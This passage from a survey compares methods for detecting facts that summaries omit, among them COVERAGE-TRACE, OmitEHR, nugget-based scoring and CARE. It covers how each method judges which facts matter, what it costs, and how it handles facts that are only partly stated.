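EVA-Score varies more between texts than BERTScore does. Across eight models, EVA-Score ranged from 0.40 to 0.50 on news articles and from 0.14 to 0.26 on book chapters. BERTScore fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.87 on the news articles to 0.82–0.84 on the book chapters.

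### Changing the source and watching the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes a fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes, rather than looking for the fact in the summary.

Suppose a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. A program changes this to "two thirds" and leaves the rest alone. A language model then calculates how probable the same summary is after each version of the source. If the summary says "nearly three quarters", it should fit the changed source worse. If it never gives the figure, the change should make little difference. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, $S$ for the summary, and $X$ and $X'$ for the two versions of the source, the measure is

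$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

and a small $\Delta$ suggests an omission. Lei and Liu's detector of silent evidence loss also compares a model's scores before and after an edit, but it examines the model's next word instead of a finished summary.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, and in each pair one summary included a given fact and the other omitted it. Karkehabadi and colleagues report AUROC, which here is the chance that a summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact, four models reached between 0.76 and 0.83. The best method that read only the summary and the fact reached 0.64. When the program made changes that belonged to a different pair, AUROC for a single replacement fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.53–0.55, so the scores depend on using the right fact.

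This measure also depends on wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in one source reversed the order of the two summaries. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such harmless rewordings, AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.62, no better than the 0.64 of the text-only method. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the summary sharing words with the source. A model-written summary that paraphrases freely would probably be harder to check. The test also gave the models at most 3,500 characters of each source, far less than a whole meeting.

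### An embedding that penalises every missing fact

Another approach is to improve the embeddings. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small model that turns a whole text into one embedding, using sets of three texts: an original, a longer rewrite with the same facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. The untrained model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, much as BERTScore can score a damaged copy above a complete paraphrase. Adeola then trained the model to place the rewrite closer, which it did in 29% of the test cases. It still placed the near-copy closer in most cases, though by a smaller margin.

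Adeola also tried both versions on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries rated by experts. The correlation between the embedding's similarity score and the experts' ratings of how consistent each summary was with its article fell from 0.21 before training to 0.02 after it.

The training explains much of this. Every rewrite kept all the facts of its original, so the model learned to treat any missing fact as a difference. But a faithful summary of a long article lacks most of the article's facts. Experts gave one summary, about a footballer and Chelsea, full marks for consistency, and its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45. (Missing facts aren't the whole explanation. The trained model also gave 0.89 to a false summary that mentioned the right people.)

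Consistency ratings don't measure what a summary left out, so a good detector of omissions need not agree with them. Relevance ratings are a fairer test because they concern the choice of content. The correlation with relevance ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.12.

The central difficulty for any measure of missing facts is that a summary has to leave things out. A measure that penalises every absent fact will mark down good summaries, while one that ignores absent facts will accept nearly empty ones. Besides checking whether each fact is present, a person or a system therefore has to judge whether it was important enough to keep.

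### Who decides which facts matter

EVA-Score relies on the writer of the reference to decide which facts matter, so it misses any facts the reference omits. Fox and colleagues found such gaps in clinicians' notes. In the method used by Karkehabadi and colleagues, whoever runs the test chooses the facts.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) learns what a summary should include from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It uses the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, which contain 2.9 million sentences, and the clinicians' summaries of them. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in the records as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. A small model then learned to predict from the record alone which sentences a clinician would include. For a new admission, this model picks the 100 likeliest sentences, an LLM checks each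 against the AI-written summary, and the program lists the missing ones.

Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries without knowing which method had produced each candidate. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. Omissions confirmed by both averaged 2.8 and 0.7, respectively. Clinicians' past choices therefore seem to be a better guide to importance than the LLM's judgement, although the review included no decoys to show how readily the clinicians confirmed candidates.

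The review doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. In a separate test, the 100 chosen sentences included on average 52% of the sentences reflected in clinicians' summaries, so the program never checks many relevant sentences, though some of them repeat others. It also learns clinicians' habits, including any tendency to omit information they should record.

A language model can write the list instead. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which GPT-4o reads the relevant documents, lists up to 30 facts and labels each one "vital" or "okay". The main score is the share of vital facts that an answer fully states. The paper compares these scores with those from professional assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, on answers from 45 system entries. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.89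 when the assessors had edited GPT-4o's list and 0.73 when they wrote their own. Agreement was weaker on individual questions, where the coefficient averaged 0.49 with the edited lists. That average rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o checked answers against the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, so much of the disagreement was about which facts belonged on the list.

Researchers can make clear whose judgement counts by describing the reader. Cachola and colleagues give a language model a reader's role, field and information needs, and ask it what a good summary for that person should include. Researchers can also combine several people's views. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes grading a fact by how many assessors consider it important, much as the Pyramid Method weights a fact by how many writers include it in their summaries.

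Without a strict judgement of importance, a list of missing facts becomes too long to use. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores each source sentence for importance and coverage, then shows clinicians the sentences that seem important and missing. It sets the thresholds so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions are not shown. The method found 89–92% of the omissions, but in the three collections with the longest sources it had to show clinicians 62–72% of the text.

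In one of these collections, the average hospital record had 359 sentences and its summary about 36. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences, or roughly 220, as important but missing from the summary. Hospital notes are repetitive, so many of those sentences probably state the same facts, but a text that covered them all would be too long for a summary.

### Cost and dependence on language models

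| Method | Who judges importance | What it needs to run | Partly stated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EVA-Score* | Writer of the reference | A reference and three language models | Match or no match |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | Whoever runs the test | A model that reveals token probabilities | Sometimes missed |
| Lin and colleagues | Clinicians' past summaries | A trained model and an LLM for 100 checks | Counts as covered |
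| Pradeep and colleagues | GPT-4o, with or without human editing | An LLM and relevant documents | No credit in the main score |
| Adeola | Nobody, as all facts count | One small embedding model | Lowers similarity by an unknown amount |

Human checking is expensive and slow. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and the NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the list of facts for one question, or one hour if they edited GPT-4o's draft. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used the same framework to list about 12 facts and check a pair of answers against them in two to three seconds.

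OmitEHR screens a summary in under 20 seconds for $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having an LLM rate every sentence in the record. It makes 100 LLM checks however long the record is. Dejl and colleagues' least accurate method compares every pair of statements, so the number of comparisons grows much faster with length. An answer with 20 statements and background texts with 60 would need 5,940 comparisons. COVERAGE-TRACE runs the model once on the original source and once for each replacement, so ten facts with three replacements each would take 31 runs.

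Methods that use less compute can still depend on an LLM indirectly. OmitEHR's small model was trained on labels from GPT-5-mini. The kappa between GPT-5-mini and each of two clinicians was 0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians.

### Facts that are only partly stated

Suppose summary A says that the bridge will reopen "in the autumn" instead of in October. Weighted recall stays at 0.51 if the check accepts this, but falls to 0.42 if it gives half credit and to 0.33 if it gives none. This choice can change the score by more than many of the differences that researchers report between systems.

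The methods differ in how much detail they require before counting a fact as covered. Jafari and colleagues count a fact only if someone who had read nothing but the answer could be confident that it was true, so "autumn" would fail. Cachola and colleagues' instructions accept a summary that addresses "the same information", so "autumn" might pass. OmitEHR treats a sentence as covered if the summary reflects it indirectly, even without its value or date. It would therefore not flag a summary that mentions a patient's breathlessness but omits its three-day duration. COVERAGE-TRACE also failed to distinguish a summary that said "two years" from one that said "several years".

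Language models also label facts as partly supported more often than people do. On the same lists of facts, GPT-4o gave this label to 18.7% and the NIST assessors to 6.6%. GPT-4o found full support for 27.2% and the assessors for 35.6%, so a score that counts only full support is lower when GPT-4o does the checking. With half credit for partial support, the scores would be close, at 36.6% for GPT-4o and 38.9% for the assessors.

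Min and colleagues avoid the "partly" category by splitting facts more finely, because they expect people to disagree about what "partly" means. "The bridge will reopen" and "the reopening is in October" would be separate facts, and an answer saying that the bridge will reopen "in the autumn" would get one of the two. However, an unweighted score would then count the reopening twice. Dejl and colleagues' two better methods scored the same model's answers 0.71 and 0.83 for completeness. The scores probably differ because one method divided the background texts into more facts.
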